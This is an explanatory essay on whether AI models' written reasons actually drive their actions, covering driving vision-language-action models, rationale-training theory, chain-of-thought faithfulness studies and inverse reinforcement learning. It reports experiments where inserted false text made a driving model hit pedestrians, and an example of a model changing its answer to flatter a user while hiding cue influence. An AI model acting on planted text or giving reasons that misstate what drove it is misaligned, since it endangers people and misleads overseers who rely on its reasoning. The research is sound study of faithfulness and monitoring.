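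The score can therefore show that a reason is specific and makes sense, but not that the driver acted on it. Under one of NVIDIA's rules, labellers should prefer the immediate cause, such as a stopped car ahead, to a background condition, such as a red light further on. A driver who noticed the light first and began to brake for it would still get the label "stopping for the car ahead", and the evaluators would have no reason to object. The labelling procedure didn't include asking the drivers, so it can hardly recover a reason that came from outside the video, such as a memory of a near miss on the same corner.

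### Better driving

For NVIDIA's purpose, a reason that helps the car drive well doesn't have to be the driver's own. The researchers compared a model trained on routes alone, one that also generated simple actions such as "steer left", and one that generated full reasons. They measured the average distance between the actual path and the best of six predicted paths over about 6 seconds.

| Output of the model | Ordinary test clips | Difficult clips |
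|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Simple actions and path | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| Reasons and path | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

Reasons helped, especially in difficult situations. About half of the improvement on difficult clips came from naming simple actions, which involves no explanation. The study didn't include a model trained on reasons from the wrong clips, so the rest of the improvement may not depend on what the reasons said.

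In a simulator where the model's decisions determined what happened next, the model left the road in 11% of 75 difficult scenarios, compared with 17% for the path-only model. The difference is fairly convincing, given reported uncertainties of 2 and 3 points. The paper also highlights a 25% reduction in close encounters with other road users, but this was a fall from 4% to 3%, which is smaller than the uncertainties of 3 and 2 points. The average distance between incidents that were the car's fault barely changed. These results don't show whether the car drives according to the reasons it writes.

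### The case for working backwards

Inferring hidden causes from outcomes is a standard way to learn in statistics, although looking at the outcome has seemed like cheating so far. A doctor does the same by working out from symptoms which illness a patient probably had and learning from the case. The reasoning behind an answer can be treated as a latent variable, which is something that statisticians assume exists but have not observed.

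In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues applied the idea to language models with the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the model attempts a problem, and the method keeps the reasoning if the answer is right. If the model fails, it gets the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. The model then trains on the successful attempts, both with and without hints. Without the hints, it would learn nothing from problems it can't yet solve.

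The mathematics starts from the chance that the model gives the right answer, added up over every rationale it might have written:

*P*(*A* | *Q*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *Q*) × *P*(*A* | *Q*, *R*).

There are far too many possible rationales to calculate this sum. Instead, suppose that a labeller who sees the answer proposes rationales from a distribution *q*(*R* | *Q*, *A*). Multiplying and dividing each term by *q* turns the sum into an average over the labeller's proposals. Because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), it follows that

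log *P*(*A* | *Q*) ≥ average under *q* of log *P*(*A* | *Q*, *R*) − KL(*q*(*R* | *Q*, *A*) ‖ *P*(*R* | *Q*)).

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, train models on a bound of this form. The first term rewards rationales that make the answer likely. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it penalizes rationales that the model would be unlikely to write without seeing the answer. A rationale that simply announces the answer does perfectly on the first term, but the second term penalizes it for this hindsight leakage.

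### When the bound is tight

The inequality holds for any labeller, even a bad one. If the labeller proposes something that the model would never write, the right-hand side becomes minus infinity, which is true but useless. The gap between the two sides is exactly KL(*q*(*R* | *Q*, *A*) ‖ *P*(*R* | *Q*, *A*)), where

*P*(*R* | *Q*, *A*) = *P*(*R* | *Q*) × *P*(*A* | *Q*, *R*) / *P*(*A* | *Q*).

The gap closes only if the labeller proposes each rationale as often as Bayes' rule implies, given the model's own probabilities and the known answer.

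Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model of shoppers on a results page assumes 60% dislike what they see and 40% are only comparing prices. It also assumes that half of the first group and a quarter of the second close the window. The model then predicts that 40% of shoppers will close it (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25), three quarters of them out of dislike. If a labeller attributes 75% of closed windows to dislike and 25% to comparing prices, the bound equals log 0.40, the true log probability of closing under the model. If the labeller always writes "didn't find any desired product", the bound is only log 0.30.

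Fine-tuning on a fixed set of labels raises this bound because it makes the labelled reasons and the actions that follow them more likely. But if the labels are far from what the model's own probabilities imply, the bound can rise without an equal improvement in the model's predictions. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) shows that the correct update averages over the distribution *P*(*R* | *Q*, *A*), which changes as the model learns, so its method keeps refreshing the rationales during training. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) instead trains a model to sample from this distribution. A reason that Claude gives once and that is saved in a file is neither refreshed during training nor produced by a model trained to sample from this distribution.

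Zhou and colleagues draw several rationales from a model that has seen the answer, then weight them to correct for that knowledge. A rationale gets more weight if the model could plausibly have written it without seeing the answer and if it usually leads to a correct answer. Using more rationales at a time makes the bound at least as tight. Exact weights are unstable for long texts, so they use an approximation that introduces some bias. They report consistent improvements over strong baselines in mathematics, science and programming.

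A model can also learn rationales without hindsight. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) sets *q* equal to *P*(*R* | *Q*), which makes the KL penalty zero. The model writes its rationale without the answer, then learns from how likely that rationale makes the answer. In the shopper example, this gives a bound of log 0.38, close to the true value. The method works less well if the model rarely finds a useful rationale by itself, which is the problem that STaR's hints address. *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (2026) applies the same theory to thoughts that aren't in words. It represents a thought as a list of numbers, and alternates between writing out the reasoning and improving the thought behind it.

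Less exact reconstructions can help too. *TraceForge* (2026) cites an earlier method in which training on reconstructed reasoning produced better models than training on answers alone, and sometimes better models than training on the original reasoning. The results were weaker in programming, which *TraceForge* links to a mismatch in style and format. Its own method trains the model that writes the reconstructions on reasoning from the same model family as the learner.

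### Whose hidden reasons?

The latent-variable argument justifies using inferred reasons to predict *A*, but it doesn't show that people had those reasons. The "true posterior" in these papers is the distribution implied by the model's own probabilities, so a model that misrepresents shoppers can match that distribution exactly and still be wrong about why they leave. This matters less in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it.

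The theory suggests that labellers could do better by splitting the Bayes calculation into two stages. Before seeing the click, the labeller would list the possible reasons and estimate how common each one is. After seeing it, the labeller would weight each reason by how likely it made the click. The labels would keep their uncertainty and couldn't include facts from later in the session, but they would still rest on the labeller's assumptions about shoppers.

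## Does a model trained on stated reasons act on them?

NVIDIA's driving model planned better paths when it also learned to write reasons, but it may not act on those reasons. Suppose a car writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Researchers can test whether the action depends on the stated reason by checking if the car would slow down whatever the text said. They can also test whether the stated reason matches the real cause by checking if the pedestrian made any difference. A car could pass the first test and fail the second if it wrote about a pedestrian who wasn't there and braked because of that sentence.

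The harm from a wrong label in the training data depends partly on whether the stated reason affects the model's path. If it does, the label can lead to a bad maneuver; otherwise, it may spoil only the explanation.

### Editing the model's own reason

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four published models: AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo. Each model writes about the scene before it plans a path. The researchers let a model write its reason, changed the text, and had the model plan again with the same images and driving history. They measured *D*, the average distance between matching points on the old and new paths.

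One edit deleted the text, and another replaced it with dots of the same length. The other three changed the decision by having a language model rewrite it (turning "nudge left" into "nudge right", for example), negating it with a template, or replacing it with a decision from another scene.

A model may react slightly to any new wording, even if the meaning is the same. The researchers therefore also tried a harmless paraphrase in each scene and subtracted its effect:

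effect of an edit = *D*(path after the edit, original path) − *D*(path after the paraphrase, original path).

Finally, they blanked the cameras and measured how far each model's path moved. The table shows each edit's effect as a percentage of that movement.

| Model and test set | Text deleted | Dots | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
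| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 19 | 18 | 14 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning. Changing the decision in ORION's text had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to meaning, and all three changes of decision moved its path considerably. But deleting its reason moved the path no more than rewording it did. The model apparently drives much the same with no reason as with its own, while a false reason can change its path. Its own reasons may mostly repeat information it already gets from the cameras.

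### How large is 19%?

Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak, partly because even the largest effect of changing the stated decision was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since no sentence should affect a driver as much as losing sight. In absolute terms, the same edit moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 0.64 m and its endpoint by 2.1 m more than a paraphrase did. Shifts of that size are substantial when a car is choosing which side of a truck to pass on.

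The edited reasons also contradicted what the model could see. A driver who hears "the path is clear" while looking at a pedestrian should give the sentence little weight, so a small effect can reflect good judgment. This explanation fits AutoVLA and ORION less well, because a string of dots, which contains no false claim, affected them more than most of the false decisions did.

Alpamayo-R1 learned only from examples, by supervised fine-tuning, while Alpamayo-1.5 also had reinforcement learning. Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly to one of the three kinds of changed decision, and Alpamayo-1.5 responded strongly to all three. Manalu and colleagues write that the models differ only in this later training, but *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger underlying model and more training data. The difference in their responses therefore can't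 be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

### Removing the named object

Manalu and colleagues tested whether a model's stated reasons change with the scene. They erased the object that the model had named as important, along with its shadow and reflections, and had the model write a new reason and plan a new path. They edited images for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. The models consistently stopped mentioning the erased object in their new reasons.

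This is encouraging, but a model that only describes what is visible would pass too. Removing objects that the reason didn't name would be a useful comparison. The new path also didn't always match the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the truck was removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed almost the same. The paper gives examples of this mismatch but doesn't report how often it occurred.

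*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which visible objects matter to a driving decision. At an intersection, a green light may be the reason the car proceeds, while a pedestrian beside the crosswalk would matter only if she stepped out, and a car parked on the shoulder doesn't matter. The researchers asked 13 models 7,285 questions about such differences. The best, a general-purpose model, answered 70.6% correctly, against 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo-1.5, which has the same language backbone, scored 36.9%. Some of that gap may come from formatting, since unreadable answers counted as wrong. Across the 13 models, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with accuracy in predicting the driver's path (−0.1), so predicting the path well is poor evidence that a model knows what matters in a scene.

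### Saying left and going right

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether a model's unedited reason matched its own path. When AutoVLA's reason included going left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from DriveLM. The paths matched in only 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about the rate expected by chance.

This seems to reverse the results of the editing test, in which Alpamayo-1.5 responded most consistently to meaning. But AutoVLA's path can match its words without being caused by them if the same images and driving instructions produce both. The measure may also be too crude for Alpamayo, because a car that nudges right around a truck can be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path, or further left if the road bends left. Even so, the typical endpoints for "left" and "right" differed by only 1 cm for Alpamayo-1.5, so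 a reader could not use the stated direction to predict where the car would end up.

### A word repeated 150 times

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber also found, in a driving simulator, that a model's text can agree with its actions without guiding them. ORION's text agreed with its choice of speed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation, which was often a higher rate than Alpamayo's. But when the researchers inserted text describing a pedestrian, an animal or a red light while the street was empty, ORION drove faster, at about 8.2 m/s instead of 6.5 m/s.

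When a text that ORION had once written before braking was inserted at every step of another run, the planned path became 0.44 m shorter over three seconds. Shuffling the text's words into nonsense had practically the same effect (0.43 m), and replacing every word with "depicts", a word from ORION's usual scene descriptions, had about twice the effect (0.85 m). In a further test, 150 repetitions of "depicts" in each part of the text shortened the path by 3.7 m. ORION's text can therefore change its driving, but the change doesn't come from what the text means.

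Alpamayo-1.5's path changed in the right direction. Text about a pedestrian in the lane shortened it by 0.35 m over two seconds, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 m. The corresponding changes for Alpamayo-R1 were 0.04 m and 0.05 m.

### When the car believes the text

A model that acts on its stated reasons is dangerous when those reasons are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles in front of a car driven by Alpamayo-1.5, which always stopped for them without intervention. They repeatedly inserted the claim that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car then hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The inserted text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car that filled the lane.

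The model's own mistakes had a similar effect. On an empty suburban route, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there, got stuck, and did not finish in any of four trials. When the text was an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time.

These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real footage, and the simulator's unfamiliar images may have made the model rely more on text. Still, the more a model's stated reasons influence its actions, the better they can explain those actions, but the more harm a false reason can do.

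A small experiment by Chembu and colleagues conflicts with the larger tests. When they gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons in a single scene, its path didn't change at all, whichever of the model's other inputs they masked. But one scene is too little evidence to outweigh those tests.

### Is reasoning a byproduct of planning?

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, proposed that training produces reasoning as a byproduct of planning, not as a cause of it. They trained models on about 50,000 driving examples, with reasons written by GPT-4.1, which had seen the path the human driver went on to take. Removing the reasons from training made little difference to planning scores, while removing the text that gave the car's speed, recent positions and route lowered them sharply. A model trained with neither images nor reasons planned as well as the full model or better.

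A car's recent motion is a strong clue to its next few seconds, so a model can score well by predicting that the motion will continue. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate paths and the required reasoning format didn't substantially restore the link between stated reasons and actions. But Manalu and colleagues point out that comparing separately trained models can't show whether a particular model uses the reason it has just written. Their edits to the written reasons support the byproduct hypothesis for ORION and mostly for AutoVLA, but Alpamayo-1.5 responded to changes in meaning, which counts against the hypothesis as a general rule.

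Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which only has to improve the action. A human annotator compared reasons from supervised and reinforcement-trained Alpamayo models in 200 scenes. Reinforcement learning often improved the path even where the reasons stayed the same or got worse, so better driving is weak evidence of better explanations.

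### Rewarding reasons that hang together

Foutter and colleagues also tried to train for faithfulness directly. Their model writes a scene description, a justification and a decision before it plans a path. A critic, a smaller model called Pinocchio, checks whether five pairs are consistent. In symbols, the whole chain scores

*F* = *R*(scene, description) × *R*(description, justification) × *R*(justification, decision) × *R*(decision, path) × *R*(justification, path),

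where each *R* is 1 if the pair is consistent and 0 if it isn't. One failure makes the total zero. During training, the reward combines the accuracy of the path with the critic's estimates for the five pairs.

A perfect score is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness as Foutter and colleagues define it, because the model could calculate its path from the images alone and separately write an explanation consistent with it. Their definition is very strict, since it requires the path to depend on the scene only through the written decision, and "turn right" doesn't specify the shape of the road.

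They tested the models on about 20,000 scenes from Germany after training on scenes from the United States.

| Training | Average path error | All five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for an accurate path | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Pinocchio's reward produced the most consistent reasons but slightly reduced accuracy. Google's Gemini both labelled the examples used to train Pinocchio and scored the results, so part of the gain may be a better fit to Gemini's judgment. The researchers also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. They report that their model responded appropriately in both words and path 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo-1.5, but the counts behind that ratio are only about five scenes and three.

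### Well-grounded reasons from imperfect teachers

Training on reasons written by another model can improve explanations in some respects. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason about Visual Persuasion?*, trained four small models to judge whether an image supports a message such as "Make coffee at home". Untrained models often called an image persuasive merely because it contained a coffee machine. Larger teacher models, which were given the correct verdict, wrote rationales that covered details, the whole scene and, in some cases, evidence against the verdict.

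After training on these rationales, 79.3% of the small models' reasons were grounded, meaning the image supported their claims. The figure was 61.5% without training and 67.6% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct verdicts. Even among the sampled teacher rationales, only 79.9% to 85.6% were grounded. The true figures may be higher, because the language model that judged groundedness tended to reject rationales that people accepted.

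A reason can be grounded in the image and still have little effect on the model's verdict. Lee and colleagues tested for this by editing each image to weaken the evidence the model had cited, then checking whether the model became less confident. The untrained models were the most sensitive to these edits. Lee and colleagues suggest that when teachers list many details, students learn to cite details that don't affect the verdict. The measure is imperfect, since annotators judged only 74.9% of the edits successful. But the explanation is a plausible account of how training on outside rationales can make a model describe the evidence better without making it rely more on that evidence.

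### Training models to disclose influences

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for reporting what changed its answer. They added cues to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favors one option, and ran the model with and without the cue to see whether its answer changed. A second model then read the reasoning written with the cue and predicted the first model's answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to acknowledge the cue's influence, and training favored versions that led the second model to predict correctly.

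On one set of logic questions, the simulator detected 87% of cue-driven answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. This improvement would help people who monitor AI systems by reading their reasoning. But the training doesn't stop models from following cues. In one example, a model writes in its reasoning that eating a husband's last donut was wrong, then writes that it will change its answer to suit the user's opinion.

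The benefit was narrow. For more general changes to a question, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The method also helped little with cues against an answer, such as a note marking it incorrect. The score for these cues, which combines detection and false alarms, rose from 53% to 57%, while the score for cues in favor of an answer rose from 34% to 72%.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used a simpler reward. They inserted a word or a biased hint into a question and rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion only if it had changed the model's decision. For example, adding "secretly" to a story about a man who finishes a colleague's report might change the model's view of his motive from kindness to a desire for credit. A faithful explanation would mention the secrecy.

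For inserted words, the correlation between a word's influence on the model's decision and the model's mention of it rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The paper gives higher figures for biased hints (0.66 and 0.61), but it reports the same two figures for a different test, so one pair may be a mistake. Supervised training taught the models to answer whether an insertion had changed their decision, but they still didn't mention the insertion when explaining themselves. The training also transferred poorly from one kind of insertion to the other.

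Cheah and colleagues warn that some labels may have become false as the model changed, because they measured influence only once, before training. Their models also wrote each explanation after the decision, so the explanation can't have caused the decision, even if it is accurate.

Both methods have an advantage over the labels in the shopping studies, because researchers can rerun a model without the cue but can't repeat a shopper's visit to a page without the phone call.

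### Can one test settle faithfulness?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and that anyone who relies on it should verify it and report the results. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects to a common test for unfaithful reasoning, in which researchers add a hint that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Written reasoning compresses a huge calculation into a few sentences, so it can leave something out without misrepresenting the rest.

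In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed other tests. When Zaman and Srivastava allowed more computation, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that an unmentioned hint can change the reasoning steps a model writes, which then change its answer. In such cases the answer depends on the written reasoning, even though that reasoning omits part of the cause.

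The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues want to keep using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all of it is faithful. Both sides want more than one test, and the driving results support them. ORION did well on a test of whether its words and actions agreed but failed one in which researchers changed the words.

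The same reasoning can be rated faithful or unfaithful depending on the classifier. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced a model. A search for set phrases rated 74.4% of the reasoning faithful, and adding language-model judges to that search raised the figure to 82.6%. A stricter judge, which required the argument to rely on the hint, rated 69.7% faithful. For one model, two of these methods differed by 30.6 percentage points, which is larger than many of the training gains such scores are meant to measure.

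## Why can behavior not settle which goal produced it?

Researchers who doubt a driving model's stated reason can edit the text and run the model again, but they can't rerun a shopper. Nor can they work out her goal from her behavior alone, because even a complete record of what she does fits many goals, including opposite ones. Results in inverse reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of inferring goals from behavior, show this limit. To choose among the goals, researchers have to assume something about how the person thinks, and a mistaken assumption can lead them to the wrong goal.

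### Rewards that explain anything

Reinforcement learning normally starts from a reward function and looks for the policy that earns the most reward, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the problem by asking which reward functions would make an observed policy optimal. The answer could help a machine learn a skill from an expert, or help a scientist find out what an animal is trying to achieve.

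A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behavior. If nothing matters to a shopper, every sequence of clicks is equally good, so the one she chose is tied for best. Lecture notes by Martin describe excluding this answer by looking for rewards that make the best action beat the second best by as much as possible. But this is only a convention for breaking ties, since a record of clicks doesn't show that people prefer their favorites by wide margins.

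Another difficulty is that different rewards can lead to exactly the same best policy. Give every state *s* (a page on a shopping site, for instance) an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), called its potential. In the notation of Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, potential shaping changes the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s*′ as follows:

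*R*₂(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*₁(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Here γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step it is delayed. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a product page has a potential of 10, while all other pages have 0. The new reward gives the shopper 9 points for opening the page and takes away 10 when she leaves it. The loss comes one step later, so it counts as 9 points when she opens the page, and the two cancel. She should therefore shop exactly as before, although someone who read the new reward function would think she loved opening product pages and hated leaving them.

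### A choice made 73% of the time

Real people are also inconsistent, so most methods allow for some noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone repeatedly chooses between A and B and picks A 73% of the time. The usual assumption is the noisy-choice rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality, under which better options are more likely but not certain:

*P*(A) = *e*^(β*R*(A)) / (*e*^(β*R*(A)) + *e*^(β*R*(B))).

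The number β measures consistency. At 0 the person might as well toss a coin, and at high values they nearly always take the option with the higher reward. Dividing the chance of A by the chance of B and taking the logarithm gives

β × [*R*(A) − *R*(B)] = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1.

The choices reveal the product of consistency and the reward gap, but neither of them separately.

| Consistency (β) | Reward gap, *R*(A) − *R*(B) | What the person would be like |
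|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prefers A, with ordinary inconsistency |
| 10 | 0.1 | Slightly prefers A, but is very sensitive to small differences |
| −1 | −1 | Prefers B, but tends to pick the worse option |

All three people pick A over B 73% of the time. Watching ten thousand more choices would measure that rate more precisely without showing which of them is choosing. Adding a third option, C, helps a little. If the person picks A over C 88% of the time, the difference in value between A and C is about twice the difference between A and B. But this is true for all three people, and for the one who tends to pick the worse option, it means that C is the favorite and A comes last.

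Some people reliably pick the worse option in particular parts of their lives. The owner of the "smart" pantry kept eating Doritos but would have preferred to eat fewer. A method that assumes β is positive would infer that the owner wanted more, and the pantry would order larger bags.

### The wrong door

A false belief can reverse the inferred goal even if the person reasons well. Suppose A is behind the left door, B is behind the right one, and a person with a consistency of 1 takes the left door 73% of the time. She prefers A by 1 if she knows what is behind each door, but she prefers B by 1 if she has them the wrong way round.

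She may also be unsure. If she gives a probability *q* to A being behind the left door, and otherwise expects it behind the right one, the condition becomes

β × (2*q* − 1) × [*R*(A) − *R*(B)] ≈ 1.

At *q* = 0.6 and β = 1, the values of prizes A and B must differ by 5, because her doubt shrinks the expected difference between the doors to a fifth of that. The same record of how often she takes a door therefore fits a mild preference for A, a strong preference for A, or a preference for B. A click log is ambiguous in the same way, because it records that a shopper pressed a button but not where she thought it would take her.

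An experimenter could tell her what is behind each door and watch again. If she switches to the right door, she was probably looking for B. This is a good test, but it also assumes that she believed the experimenter and that her actions now follow her wishes.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no number of experiments of this kind would settle which goal produced a person's behavior. Their proof assumes an observer who already knows exactly how the environment works and what the person would do in every possible situation, and so has nothing left to learn from watching.

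They describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is the reward function and the planner *p* is everything that turns wishes into actions, including skill, bias and error. A pair is compatible with the person's policy π if the planner turns the reward function into that policy, written *p*(*R*) = π. The theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, some planner *p* satisfies *p*(*R*) = π.

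The proof takes one line, because *p* can be a planner that produces π whatever the reward. So even someone who knew everything a shopper does couldn't tell from that alone whether she wants the cheapest washer, the most expensive one or no washer at all. The theorem doesn't assume the actor is human, so it also applies to the goals people attribute to AI systems.

An assistant can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Its regret is how much less reward its policy earns than the best policy would, measured by the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which shows that for any policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible. The person's behavior alone can't rule out any reward function, including that one.

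### Why simplicity doesn't help

A planner that ignores its reward is a contrived explanation, and scientists usually reject such explanations in favor of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show, more surprisingly, that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each pair in the table reproduces the person's behavior perfectly.

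| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for a shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and simply behaves this way |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes everything she does and always picks the worst action |
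| The true planner, reversed | The true reward, reversed | She wants the opposite of what she really wants and is just as wrong about how to get it |

The top three pairs are almost as simple as any explanation can be. Running a planner on its reward produces π, so a program for any compatible pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each of the top three needs only that program and a few extra lines.

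The reversed pair is about as simple as the true one, because it is just the true planner and the true reward with two minus signs that cancel out. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is much more complex than the top three, so a preference for simplicity would favor the wrong answers. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgment. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include the size of such effects for every person and product.

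This last part is a conjecture, since nobody has a complete description of a human planner to measure. The results also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the true pair, making that pair the simplest, but they would already have to know which pair is true.

### What people assume about one another

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about one another's goals, but point out that their theorem applies to human observers too. People who agree must therefore share assumptions that they didn't get from behavior alone, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them, combined with enough data, would be sufficient to infer the rest.

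The theorem therefore shows that part of every inferred goal comes from the observer, not that every inferred goal is wrong. That part varies between observers because people only partly share these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

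*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) builds this dependence into its method. It describes an inferred motive as a projection, in the mathematical sense, of behavior onto a set of possibilities that the analyst has chosen. The analyst fixes some factors in advance and learns the others from the data. For the person who picks A 73% of the time, an analyst could fix β at 1 and learn a reward gap, or fix the gap and learn how consistent the person is. The framework also allows for optimism, biased beliefs and other departures from ideal reasoning. It doesn't determine which factors to fix, but it makes that choice explicit, whereas a one-sentence label in a training file hides it.

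### When the difference doesn't matter

Another objection is that we don't need to choose between two goals that predict the same behavior. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the theorem by one of its authors, grants this for physics. If two theories make identical predictions, no data will change their relative probability, but a physicist can use either one.

Skalse and Abate point out that when software infers a reward only to imitate someone, the reward needn't match that person's real intentions, as long as it helps the software imitate them. The same is true of software that only has to predict what people will do. But an assistant that acts on the inferred goal will bring the person different things depending on which of two goals it infers, even if both predicted her past choices equally well.

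In practice, researchers assume that people are at least roughly rational, which excludes the reversed person. This assumption is sensible, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree that existing methods can perform well on well-specified problems. The risk is misspecification, a wrong assumption about how the actor turns goals and beliefs into actions.

### Which mistakes are harmless

Some wrong assumptions about how an actor chooses its actions do no harm. Skalse and Abate (2023) studied three common models of the actor, assuming unlimited data, and worked out which wrong assumptions still lead to an inferred reward with the same best policies as the true one.

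The strictest model assumes that people always act optimally, and it tolerates no misspecification. The noisy-choice rule tolerates a lot, since the actual person doesn't have to follow its formula as long as she takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. The maximum causal entropy model, which assumes that people value some randomness in their actions as well as the reward, falls between the two.

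Fewer errors in the noisy-choice rule are harmless if the inferred reward also has to rank every other policy correctly, for example because the best one isn't available. The only harmless error is then a wrong value of β. An analyst who assumes that β is 1 when it is really 10 will overestimate the gap between A and B tenfold, but will still rank all the options correctly. This holds only for positive values, so the analyst can still be wrong about the person who prefers B.

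None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of what actions lead to. This is a serious limitation because researchers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily, and estimates of people's actual rates vary widely. In 2023, Skalse and Abate counted an inferred reward as right only if it gave exactly the right policies or ranking. They expected a nearly correct discount rate to give a nearly correct result, but left the question for later work.

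### How small errors grow

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means they rank all policies the same way, 1 means they rank them in opposite ways, and 0.5 means they are roughly unrelated. The paper proves that if the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, no method based on the standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5.

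Behavior can't settle which goal produced it because a reward function can be altered, through potential shaping, without changing the behavior it produces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shopper can go straight to the checkout or read the reviews first, and that she dislikes the detour by 5 points. A second reward function adds 990 points for opening the reviews and subtracts 1,000 for moving on from them. At a discount rate of 0.99 these changes cancel (990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0), so an analyst who assumes this rate can't tell the two reward functions apart and may report either. If her actual rate is 0.98, the changes add 10 points (990 − 0.98 × 1,000). The detour is then worth 5 points under the second reward function but still loses 5 under the first.

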